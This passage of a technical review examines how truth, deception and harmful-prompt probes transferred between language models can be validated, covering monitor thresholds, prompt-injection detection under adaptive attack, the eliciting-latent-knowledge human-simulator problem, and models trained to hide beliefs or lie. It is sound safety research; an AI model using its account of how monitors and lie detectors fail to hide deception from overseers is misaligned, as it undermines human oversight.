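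A modest shift in scores is enough to cause this. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 5 percent threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If that average rises by 1.15 standard deviations in the new setting, 31 percent of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. The AUROC on XSTest was still 0.97 because it measures only how well the scores separate that dataset's harmless prompts from its own unsafe ones.

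The fix is to set the threshold on harmless prompts like those the monitor will process. Alpman and Altun repeatedly split 250 harmless XSTest prompts in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The false alarm rate returned to about 5 percent. As they point out, this would happen with any score, even a useless one, because the halves are interchangeable. The informative figure is the share of unsafe prompts caught at that rate, which was 81 percent for the transferred mean difference, 86 percent for the native one and 51 percent for transferred logistic regression.

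A threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate on 125 calibration prompts depends on about six of them, and the true rate can differ from 5 percent by about 4 points either way. Most real traffic is harmless, so practical monitors usually need much lower false-alarm rates and far more calibration prompts.

AUROC can also stay high when detection drops at low false-alarm rates. Alpman and Altun let an attacker try 20 different endings for each prompt injection. The transferred probe's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it caught half of the attacks, compared with 83 percent for a native probe.

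### Steering on harder problems

An easy test can miss the damage a steering vector does. One example is Vitenko's continue vector, which shortens reasoning by making models check their work less. The table compares results on 400 ordinary maths problems with results on 128 competition problems.

| Model | Ordinary problems, unsteered accuracy | Change with steering | Competition problems, unsteered accuracy | Change with steering |
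|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.2% | −2.1 points | 50.0% | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | −0.1 | 72.7% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.0% | −0.6 | 76.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 99.2% | −0.8 | 83.4% | −5.6 |

Steering the larger models seems to barely reduce accuracy on the ordinary problems, although the 235B model's error rate doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. Vitenko had allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 point when tuning the strength for the larger models, but that limit did not protect accuracy on harder problems.

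The transfer is probably not the main cause of the accuracy loss. The 1.7B model, where the vector came from, lost the most accuracy. Mean-difference vectors computed in the larger models also reduced accuracy on competition problems, by an estimated 2.4 points in the 8B model and 3.9 in the 30B, although they shortened answers less. In the 1.7B model, the loss on a standard maths benchmark grew from nothing at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. Hard problems may need more of the checks that the vector removes, but Vitenko's tests do not separate this from other effects of steering.

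Vitenko counted a method as safe only if the 95 percent interval for its accuracy change stayed above −2 points. None of the methods passed on competition problems, though three of the intervals included zero. With so few problems, an interval can be wide enough to include both no change and a loss of 2 points or more.

### Steering varies between prompts and settings

An average effect can hide changes in both directions. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' GPQA tests on Gemma-3-12B, the hint came from a supposed Stanford professor. Steering made the model start mentioning the hint in 22 percent of its answers (about 31) and stop mentioning it in 16 percent (about 22), a net gain of 6 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. When the hint was an unethical insider tip, the figures were 28 and 9 percent, which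 is much stronger evidence that steering increases mentions of the hint.

They also moved vectors between hints and datasets within each model. Where they built a vector hardly changed its effect, which depended mostly on where they used it. In Gemma-3-12B, vectors built and tested on the same dataset raised mentions of the professor's hint by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on GPQA, and vectors built on the other datasets followed a similar pattern. So if a transferred vector does little in a new setting, a native vector built there may do no better.

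Other work also finds that vectors carry over unevenly. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steers models toward either their own knowledge or the text in the prompt when the two conflict. With the direction and strengths chosen on one dataset and left unchanged, accuracy in Mistral-7B rose by 2 to 21 points on four others. The smallest gain was on a dataset where accuracy was already 93 percent. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) moved vectors between languages and raised the average success rate from 12 to 20 percent, but the gains varied by language and figure of speech.

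A vector may also need a different strength in the new setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) built vectors in ordinary chat and used them while the same models worked as agents, calling tools over several turns. The strength that produced half of the maximum effect rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for one of the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase is less certain, because it appeared in only one model and its interval included zero in a stricter analysis.

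Researchers often report the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the old one. Pinto traces this type of measure to Tan and colleagues (2024). For that Qwen vector, the ratio was about 10 at one strength and 0.8 at another, so it could seem to work either much better or slightly worse in agents. A tester needs to try several strengths in the new setting and choose the final one using prompts outside the test set.

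### What a side-effect test should include

Measuring only the target behaviour can make a broken model look like a success. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Gemma-2-27B's native refusal direction, the model stopped refusing, but every response became repetitive. Fluency checks should therefore count loops, incoherent answers and answers that reach the length limit. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, steering raised the share of incoherent answers by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. They had kept only questions the unsteered model answered coherently, so this share could hardly have fallen.

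Tests of general ability should be hard enough to show a drop in accuracy and should include tasks unrelated to the concept. Nguyen and colleagues found their largest accuracy loss, 7 points, for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU, the same combination in which steering worked best. Evaluators should check the language of each answer separately, because a model can switch to Chinese, as Vitenko's 1.7B model often did, and still get the answer right.

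The most specific check measures closely related behaviours that should stay the same. A refusal vector, for example, should not make a model reject harmless requests, a problem that *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes in earlier work. The hint vectors might have made models mention the hint more by making them rely on it more, so Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often the model chose the hinted answer. On MMLU, that rate rose only from 32 to 35 percent in Gemma-3-12B, while the share of those answers that did not mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent.

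The tester should make similar comparisons to distinguish a truth vector from one for confidence, refusal or agreement with the user. For example, if the vector makes a model reject a user's false claims more often, the tester should check whether the model also rejects true claims more often, which would mean the vector has made it more disagreeable rather than more truthful.

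## Why is validation circular without trusted labels?

Every test described so far relies on someone knowing the right answers. A tester compares a probe's scores with labels, trains a native probe on labels, or judges whether a steered model's answers have become more truthful. For the meaning of "fruta", a dictionary is enough. But a truth direction would be most valuable for statements that only the strong model can judge, and there the tests become circular:

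1. To show that a direction tracks truth in the strong model, the tester needs statements whose truth is known.
2. Where the strong model surpasses its supervisors, the labels have to come from people, from the weak model, or from probes trained on the judgments of either.
3. The transferred direction came from the same sources, because researchers built it from the weak model's hidden states and from labels of this kind.
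4. If the direction tracks truth, it will mostly agree with the labels. If it tracks what the supervisor would say, it will agree with them too.

Testing a vector by steering is also circular, because a vector that pushed the strong model toward its supervisor's beliefs would produce answers that the supervisor marks as true. Avoiding this circularity requires trusted labels, meaning labels whose correctness does not depend on the direction, the weak model or the supervisor being tested.

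### Why more data may not help

Let T be the hypothesis that the direction tracks truth, and S the hypothesis that it tracks what the supervisor believes. By Bayes' rule, each test item changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(score | T) / P(score | S).

Suppose that under either hypothesis, the direction gives the correct score for its concept 95 percent of the time. If a statement is true and the supervisor believes it, a high score has probability 0.95 under both hypotheses. A high score therefore multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95, and a low score by 0.05/0.05, so the odds don't change even after 10,000 such items. The items do count against other hypotheses, such as that the direction is noise, which is why a high AUROC can seem like better evidence for T than it is.

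If a statement is true but the supervisor rejects it, a high score has probability 0.95 under T and 0.05 under S, so one high score can turn even odds into 19 to 1 in favor of T. But the tester has to know that the statement is true.

If the labels come from the supervisor, the statements the supervisor mislabels favour a direction that tracks the supervisor's beliefs over one that tracks truth. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20 of 1,000 statements, and each direction matches what it tracks 95% of the time. The direction that tracks the supervisor's beliefs will match about 950 of the labels. The one that tracks truth will match about 931 of the 980 correct labels and 1 of the 20 wrong ones, or 932 in total. A tester who picks the direction with the higher measured accuracy will therefore pick the one that tracks the supervisor's beliefs.

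### The reporter that simulates a human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a well-known version of this problem, in which a hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

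To predict that video, the model must also have predicted the tampering. The proposal is therefore to train a reporter, an additional component that uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different reporters would answer all of those correctly. One, the direct translator, converts what the prediction model has computed into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Their answers differ only when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow, which is when people need the reporter. Both have the same training loss, and if people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator's loss is lower.

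Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. This would penalise a reporter that simulates those people, but not one that reasons as well as any person could. AI assistants could improve people's understanding of the vault, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. These worst-case arguments show only that training could produce a reporter that simulates people.

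A linear probe can only detect what the hidden state already contains, so it could track "what people would conclude" only if the strong model computes something like that. A model that predicts human writing probably does. A transferred probe could also track the wrong concept more directly, because a perfect map between the two models would make it copy the weak model.

### What a truth probe may have learned instead

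*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) makes a similar argument about ordinary probes. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can label a statement reliably only if they can establish whether it is true. For statements they can label, truth may coincide with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists", so the probe may have learned one of these properties instead. A tester can exclude some of these alternatives by choosing different statements, but excluding all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

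Their experiments on LLaMA-30B found one case where labels can show that a probe tracks something other than truth. Probes trained on statements without negation were right on 81 to 83 percent of new scientific facts, but on only 37 to 41 percent of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 percent. The researchers could detect this failure because they knew which negated statements were true. The same test can't show whether a probe tracks what is commonly believed instead of what is true on questions where nobody knows if the common belief is right.

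### Training a truth probe without labels

If labels are the problem, one response is to look for truth without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into two statements, one with each possible answer. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like those of a claim and its denial. For each question, it minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

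The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter k, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe has the lowest possible loss.

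The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The unsupervised probes then detected the review's sentiment no better than chance. Two simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many CCS runs.

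In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt.

Requiring the probe to obey more laws of probability would not solve this. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not both. Any consistent person's beliefs would pass such tests too.

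CCS also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers use labels to decide. Labels help them choose a prompt too. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved the accuracy of the unsupervised probes, but without labels nobody would have known which prompt was better.

Newer label-free methods can work well on some tasks but fail on others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that outperformed prompting with human labels at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right only 60 percent of the time. The dataset records who wrote each post, so the researchers could measure accuracy. The same method did no better than chance when the goal was to prefer poems that mention the sun, because models do not naturally associate the sun with a poem's quality.

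Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too easy. They built datasets in which another feature was more prominent than truth, one answer was more common than the other, or some questions had no definite answer. No method they tested, including those that learn from labels on easier tasks, performed reliably on any of these. Combining methods only partly helped.

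A method that works without labels can also need them for validation. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a measure of how complex the hidden states are to pick the lie from a pair of answers. It picked correctly on every question in three models (18, 40 and 34 questions). Nyoma also transferred a deception probe between model families with an average AUROC of 0.933.

These tests used simple facts with known answers, and most of the lies came from role-play instructions. In one of the probe experiments, all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have detected the template. When both the model family and the way of eliciting lies changed, the average AUROC fell to 0.821. The results provide evidence about instructed lies on easy questions, but little evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows.

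### Two kinds of missing label

Labels for facts about the world can be missing because nobody has found the answer yet. Whether a long computer program contains a hidden flaw, for example, does not depend on any model. But there may be no outside record to settle whether the strong model believes the program is safe, or whether it is trying to mislead its user about it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that labels are hard to obtain for things only a superhuman system knows, and that there isn't even a well-defined procedure for establishing the right label for what a model itself knows.

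A probe trained on labels for truth may instead track what the model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on models' own answers. The probes' scores appeared to track the model's belief more than the answer's correctness, and they predicted whether the model would retract the answer.

Some datasets cannot separate truth from a model's default belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines default belief by sampling five answers from the model's usual assistant persona, and discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. This suits the paper's aim of testing whether a probe can recover knowledge that the model contradicts while playing a role. But truth and default belief coincide on every remaining question, so the data provide no evidence about which one a probe tracks.

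Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

One reason is that apparent deception can be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may not intend to mislead anyone, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. Role-play can also look like deception. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure and described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the answer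 dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. When Gemini was playing a MASK character, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A tester who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini in both cases could mislabel its responses to the Qwen prompt.

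Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they have a good idea of what it wants. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same conversation. A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, but if that reasoning is used for labels, any deception the model does not write about would be labelled honest. A detector that only recognises explicit talk of deceiving could then get a perfect score.

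*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes this circularity in lie detection. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting.

The researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief, such as an assumption that the user is female. They confirmed that the models wrote about the hidden belief in their reasoning, and in some cases tested whether it affected other tasks. The detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied because a prompt told them to. For the trained models, it was 0.50 to 0.65.

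Part of this drop comes from the alarm thresholds, because AUROC fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75. Another model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also caution that some labels may still be wrong. Without trusted labels, even a failed test is ambiguous, because the labels may be wrong rather than the detector.

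### Answers that people can check later

Validation is only partly circular when the true answers eventually become known. Suppose a supervisor judges whether each of 200 programs contains a security flaw, and later tests prove 20 of the judgments wrong. Those 20 programs help show whether the transferred probe tracks truth or the supervisor's belief. If the probe matches the test result on 14 and the supervisor on 6, that is good evidence that it tracks truth. If a probe would match whichever one it tracks 80 percent of the time, each program changes the odds by a factor of 4. Together, the 20 programs shift the odds by 4¹⁴⁻⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of truth over the supervisor's belief. The evidence would be weaker if the programs were related or if other hypotheses also fit the scores.

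However, questions people can eventually answer may differ from those they can't. For example, a probe might track the truth about programs that are easy to test but the supervisor's judgments about those that aren't. A later check can also be fooled, as a convincing fake diamond could pass a second inspection. If the probe is supposed to prevent irreversible harm, the answer may come too late.

Checking a claim later also doesn't show whether the model believed it. For example, finding a flaw in a program that the model called safe shows that the claim was false, but not whether the model knew this when it made the claim.

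### Can weak labels bring out correct knowledge?

A strong model can sometimes learn more from weak labels than its supervisor knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on the result. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

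If a weak model is 60 percent accurate, and a strong model reaches 70 percent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 percent when trained on correct ones, training on weak labels recovers half the gap. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Encouraging confident answers during training raised this to nearly 80 percent of the gap. GPT-4 recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

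These results show that a supervisor's errors do not have to limit what the strong model learns. Larger models copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did. But the strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors.

The researchers could measure how much of the gap they had recovered only because they had correct labels. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the strong model agrees with it on 80 percent. The strong model could be 90 percent accurate, if every disagreement corrects an error, or 50 percent accurate, if every disagreement is a new error, and there is no way to tell which without correct labels.

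Correct labels can also improve the training itself. On language tasks, using them to decide when to stop training recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the weak labels did. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because it is impossible without the correct labels.

One of their experiments is closer to a truth probe. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy in the original strong models and 78 percent after those models had been trained on weak labels. The weak training made the correct answers easier to detect with a linear probe, but the researchers still needed correct labels to train that probe.

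They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models had not learned to predict what weaker models would say, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so imitating a human supervisor may be easier for them. The strong models had also seen human-level answers to similar tasks in their original training data, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.

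*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simple method often makes the strong model worse than its weak supervisors when the data change. Learning how much weight to give each of several weak models worked much better. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels can be especially damaging after such a change, and treats deciding which weak labels to trust as the main task.

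*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows in a mathematical framework that training on biased weak labels does not in general converge on the right answer, even with unlimited data. More of the same data does not solve the problem in the example with even odds either.

This reply also applies less directly to a transferred direction. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model's existing knowledge can override bad labels. A frozen direction gets no such correction, so any improvement over the weak model has to come from the map.

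### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Capable models may come to share concepts because they learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, a map that aligns two models in general might also carry the concept of truth from one to the other.

The evidence is mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes how Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for chance agreement. After this correction, overall similarity mostly stopped increasing with model size, but larger models still had more similar sets of close neighbours for each input. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found strong agreement in the overall layout and weaker agreement within neighbourhoods. The two findings may be compatible, because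 the first is about how agreement changes with model size and the second is about how much agreement there is. Neither shows that a particular concept has the same direction after mapping.

Some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more alike (0.864 on a common similarity measure) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped related concepts together, but only one grouped synonyms. This is more consistent with the models sharing statistics about which words appear together than with their sharing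 meaning.

It is also unclear whether convergence continues as models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the reported trend for stronger language models to align better with vision models levels off among recent language models.

Both models can process the inputs used in all these comparisons and the anchor texts used to fit a map. Agreement on these inputs is weak evidence about concepts that only the strong model can represent or judgments that only it can make.

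Even if the two models' representations converged completely, that would not show which direction represents truth. If capable models share a concept of truth, they probably also share a concept of what people believe, because both help predict human writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction separating falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. A perfect map would transfer either direction equally well, so if the weak model's probe tracked popular belief, the transferred probe would too.

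## What can stand in for trusted labels?

Without trusted labels for the questions that matter, a tester has to rely on an assumption, for example that a probe which works on easy questions will also work on hard ones. Each substitute for labels can expose some bad probes, so the question is which others it would miss.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can train a copy of a model to hold a particular belief, or to give false answers in a known pattern. They then know both the truth and how the copy will behave. This assumes that a planted state resembles one that arises naturally.

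In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 quirky models, using eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model accepted a sum under Bob's name only if the first digit was one too high.

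On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either. Mallen and colleagues then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. In the middle layers, most probes' outputs still matched the correct answer, and the best type of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In later layers, some probes' outputs matched the model's false answer instead. They therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe reaches 95 percent of its best above-chance AUROC.

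One could run the same test on a transferred truth probe by training a copy of the strong model to repeat mistakes that its supervisors are known to make, keeping the map and the probe frozen, and scoring the probe only on questions that the copy answers wrongly. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe follows the truth, and one near 0 would mean that it follows the copy's answers. The test would help with the trivia probes discussed earlier, which may have detected only the letter a model was about to choose.

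Planting can also provide labels for what a model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers got the best results in every setting by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which often revealed the secret without using activations. A transferred probe for hidden knowledge should be compared with this much simpler method.

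### Do planted states resemble natural ones?

A common way to plant a belief is to train a model on generated documents from a fictional world in which the belief is true. As Smith and colleagues point out, checking whether the model then believes it requires the same methods as checking any other belief. The model may also be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts. So how far the planted label can be trusted depends on the methods used to confirm it.

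Planting a fact can also leave traces. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it has any "surprising beliefs" is an effective way to discover a planted fact, because the training documents tended to describe the fact as surprising. A probe could pick up the same trace and appear to detect belief. The paper recommends checking for such shortcuts and making sure the documents don't call the fact unexpected.

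The training method also affects how easy it is to detect a state that researchers have planted in a model. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, the best type of probe recovered 76 percent of the gap on hard questions when training changed the model through small added matrices, and 69 percent when it changed all the weights. The difference is modest, but the false answers were the same in both cases, so they don't explain it.

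*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using models that their developers have censored, so researchers don't have to plant a secret. Before training truth probes for Chinese models, the researchers rebuilt an earlier deception probe in Llama 3.3 70B and got an AUROC of 0.963, matching the published result. This step is worth copying because it helps distinguish a coding error from a real failure. Using censored models still requires someone who knows the suppressed facts, so it can test a probe on knowledge that a model hides but not on knowledge that people lack.

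### Proofs, code tests and forecasts

Some answers become available after the probe has given its score. A proof checker can verify a proof, a computer can run a program, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. None of these results depends on what the supervisor believed. The tester has to record the scores before the result is known, and has to assume that the probe works the same way on questions nobody can ever check.

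In a small example, Bakker and Louizos used a probe to score each maths solution after the model had written 128 tokens, when 93 to nearly 100 percent of the training and validation solutions were still unfinished. The final answers then showed which solutions were correct. Comparing the probe's scores with these answers showed that it had failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, and nobody had to judge the model's reasoning.

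Mechanical checks also have gaps. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Failing to find a proof also doesn't make a claim false. If a tester labels claims "true" when a proof is found and "false" otherwise, a probe that only detects whether a claim is easy to prove will score well. Each claim labelled false therefore needs a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Code tests can miss flaws, so a program that passes them all may still contain one.

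Forecasts are hard to use in place of trusted labels for two reasons. The answer may have been in the model's training data, which is why *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a comparison of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, repeated its analysis on a clean subset of 414 of its 568 questions. Chance also limits how well any probe can do. If half the events have a 70 percent chance of happening and the other half have a 30 percent chance, a probe that reads these probabilities perfectly will have an AUROC of only 0.70.

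A probe that works on checkable questions may not work on others if they are too different. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this with probes in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect lies told to please the user. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it mostly ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

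Testing a probe on another kind of question is better evidence that it generalizes than testing it on more questions of the same kind. Suppose a probe succeeds on five kinds of checkable question. Even if these were a random sample of all kinds, the probe could still fail on up to 45 percent of kinds at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Testing ten thousand questions of each kind wouldn't change that figure. The sample also isn't random, because it leaves out every kind that nobody can check.

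### Moving from easy questions to hard ones

People can often label the easy questions in a subject. The tester validates the probe on those, then moves to harder questions, assuming that the probe still detects the same thing when the questions become too hard to label.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In the addition task, for example, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's false labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. Training on the easy questions therefore recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. More capable base models did better.

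Results varied widely around the average. The same type of probe recovered 92 percent of the gap for review sentiment but only 40 percent for science questions, excluding two datasets where the gap was too small to measure.

Canavan and colleagues tested a probe further from its training data. They trained it on statements comparing two numbers and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The AUROC was 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version. On political statements, the probe had a more worrying failure that the number comparisons could not have revealed. Its scores matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct.

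To measure the decay, the tester compares the transferred probe with a native one at every level that has labels. The figures here are invented:

| Difficulty | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Share of d′ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 64% |

The transferred probe's AUROC falls by 0.23. The native probe's also falls, by 0.16, probably because the model itself has learned less about hard questions. The last column shows the part of the drop that the transfer adds. This part grows faster at the higher levels, which is a bad sign for level 5. A steady trend would be more reassuring, but a probe that reproduces human judgement could also show one and fail only where people can no longer label the answers.

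A method that needs no labels for the hard questions can warn that the model has entered an unfamiliar state. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x for each question. They computed the average μ and covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new question was:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. A tester could use it to decide when to ignore a truth probe, though a natural change in the model's state may be less distinct than one researchers have planted.

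### Passing a probe through a chain of models

A similar idea is to transfer the probe in steps, first from the weak model to a slightly stronger one, where people can still check most of its answers, and then to the next.

To measure how much a second step degrades a probe, Alpman and Altun transferred probes through 24 two-step chains among their four Qwen and Gemma models, using separate anchor texts for each step. The table shows how much of the directly transferred probe's above-chance AUROC remained after the two-step transfer.

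| Task | Median chain | Worst chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Database query or general question | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Harmful or harmless request (JailbreakBench) | 97.2% | 47.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 95.7% | 63.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 47.8% |

The typical loss is small, but someone without labels for the last model can't tell whether their chain is typical. If direct transfer on JailbreakBench gives an AUROC of 0.95, the worst chain would lower it to about 0.71.

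Comparing the chained transfer with a direct one would expose many of these failures. The tester transfers the probe to the last model both directly and through the chain, then correlates the two sets of scores on unlabelled text. A low correlation means at least one route has damaged the probe. A high correlation is weaker evidence that the transfers worked, because both routes start from the same probe and carry over its mistakes.

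The largest of the four models in these chains is also only about three times the size of the smallest, and the chains ran in every order, including from stronger models to weaker ones. The results therefore measure the damage from an additional map, but give little evidence about what happens when each model has information that the previous one lacks.

### Combining probes from several models

If several weak models each supply a probe, the tester can average them and hope that their errors cancel. Alpman and Altun transferred mean differences from every model outside the receiving model's family, scaled each to length one, and took the average. They then calculated how much of the remaining gap this closed:

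(averaged AUROC − single-source AUROC) / (native AUROC − single-source AUROC).

The median was 38 percent on MATH-500, 44 percent on TruthfulQA and 46 percent for unsafe prompts. These figures exclude receiving models where a single source already did as well as the native probe. On TruthfulQA, the share ranged from 25 to 74 percent across the six receiving models.

AUROC rose by only 0.006 to 0.018. The native probe in the formula is also a mean difference, which is not the best native probe for TruthfulQA. In the original four models, a native probe with some correction for scatter reached 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the mean difference. Averaging would close a much smaller share of the gap to that better probe.

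A simple formula shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose k probes have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding sources reduces the second term, the independent part, but does not change the first. A second source removes half of the independent part, and a third removes only another sixth of the original amount. This roughly matches Alpman and Altun's results, in which adding a second model family produced gains of 0.003 to 0.011 and adding a third produced gains of 0.0006 to 0.0036.

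We don't know how large ρ is for truth probes, but language models' answers suggest it could be high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. With ρ = 0.77, averaging three sources would reduce the error variance by 15 percent, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 23 percent. With ρ = 0.2, three sources would reduce it by 53 percent.

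Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Choosing better sources may therefore make their errors less independent.

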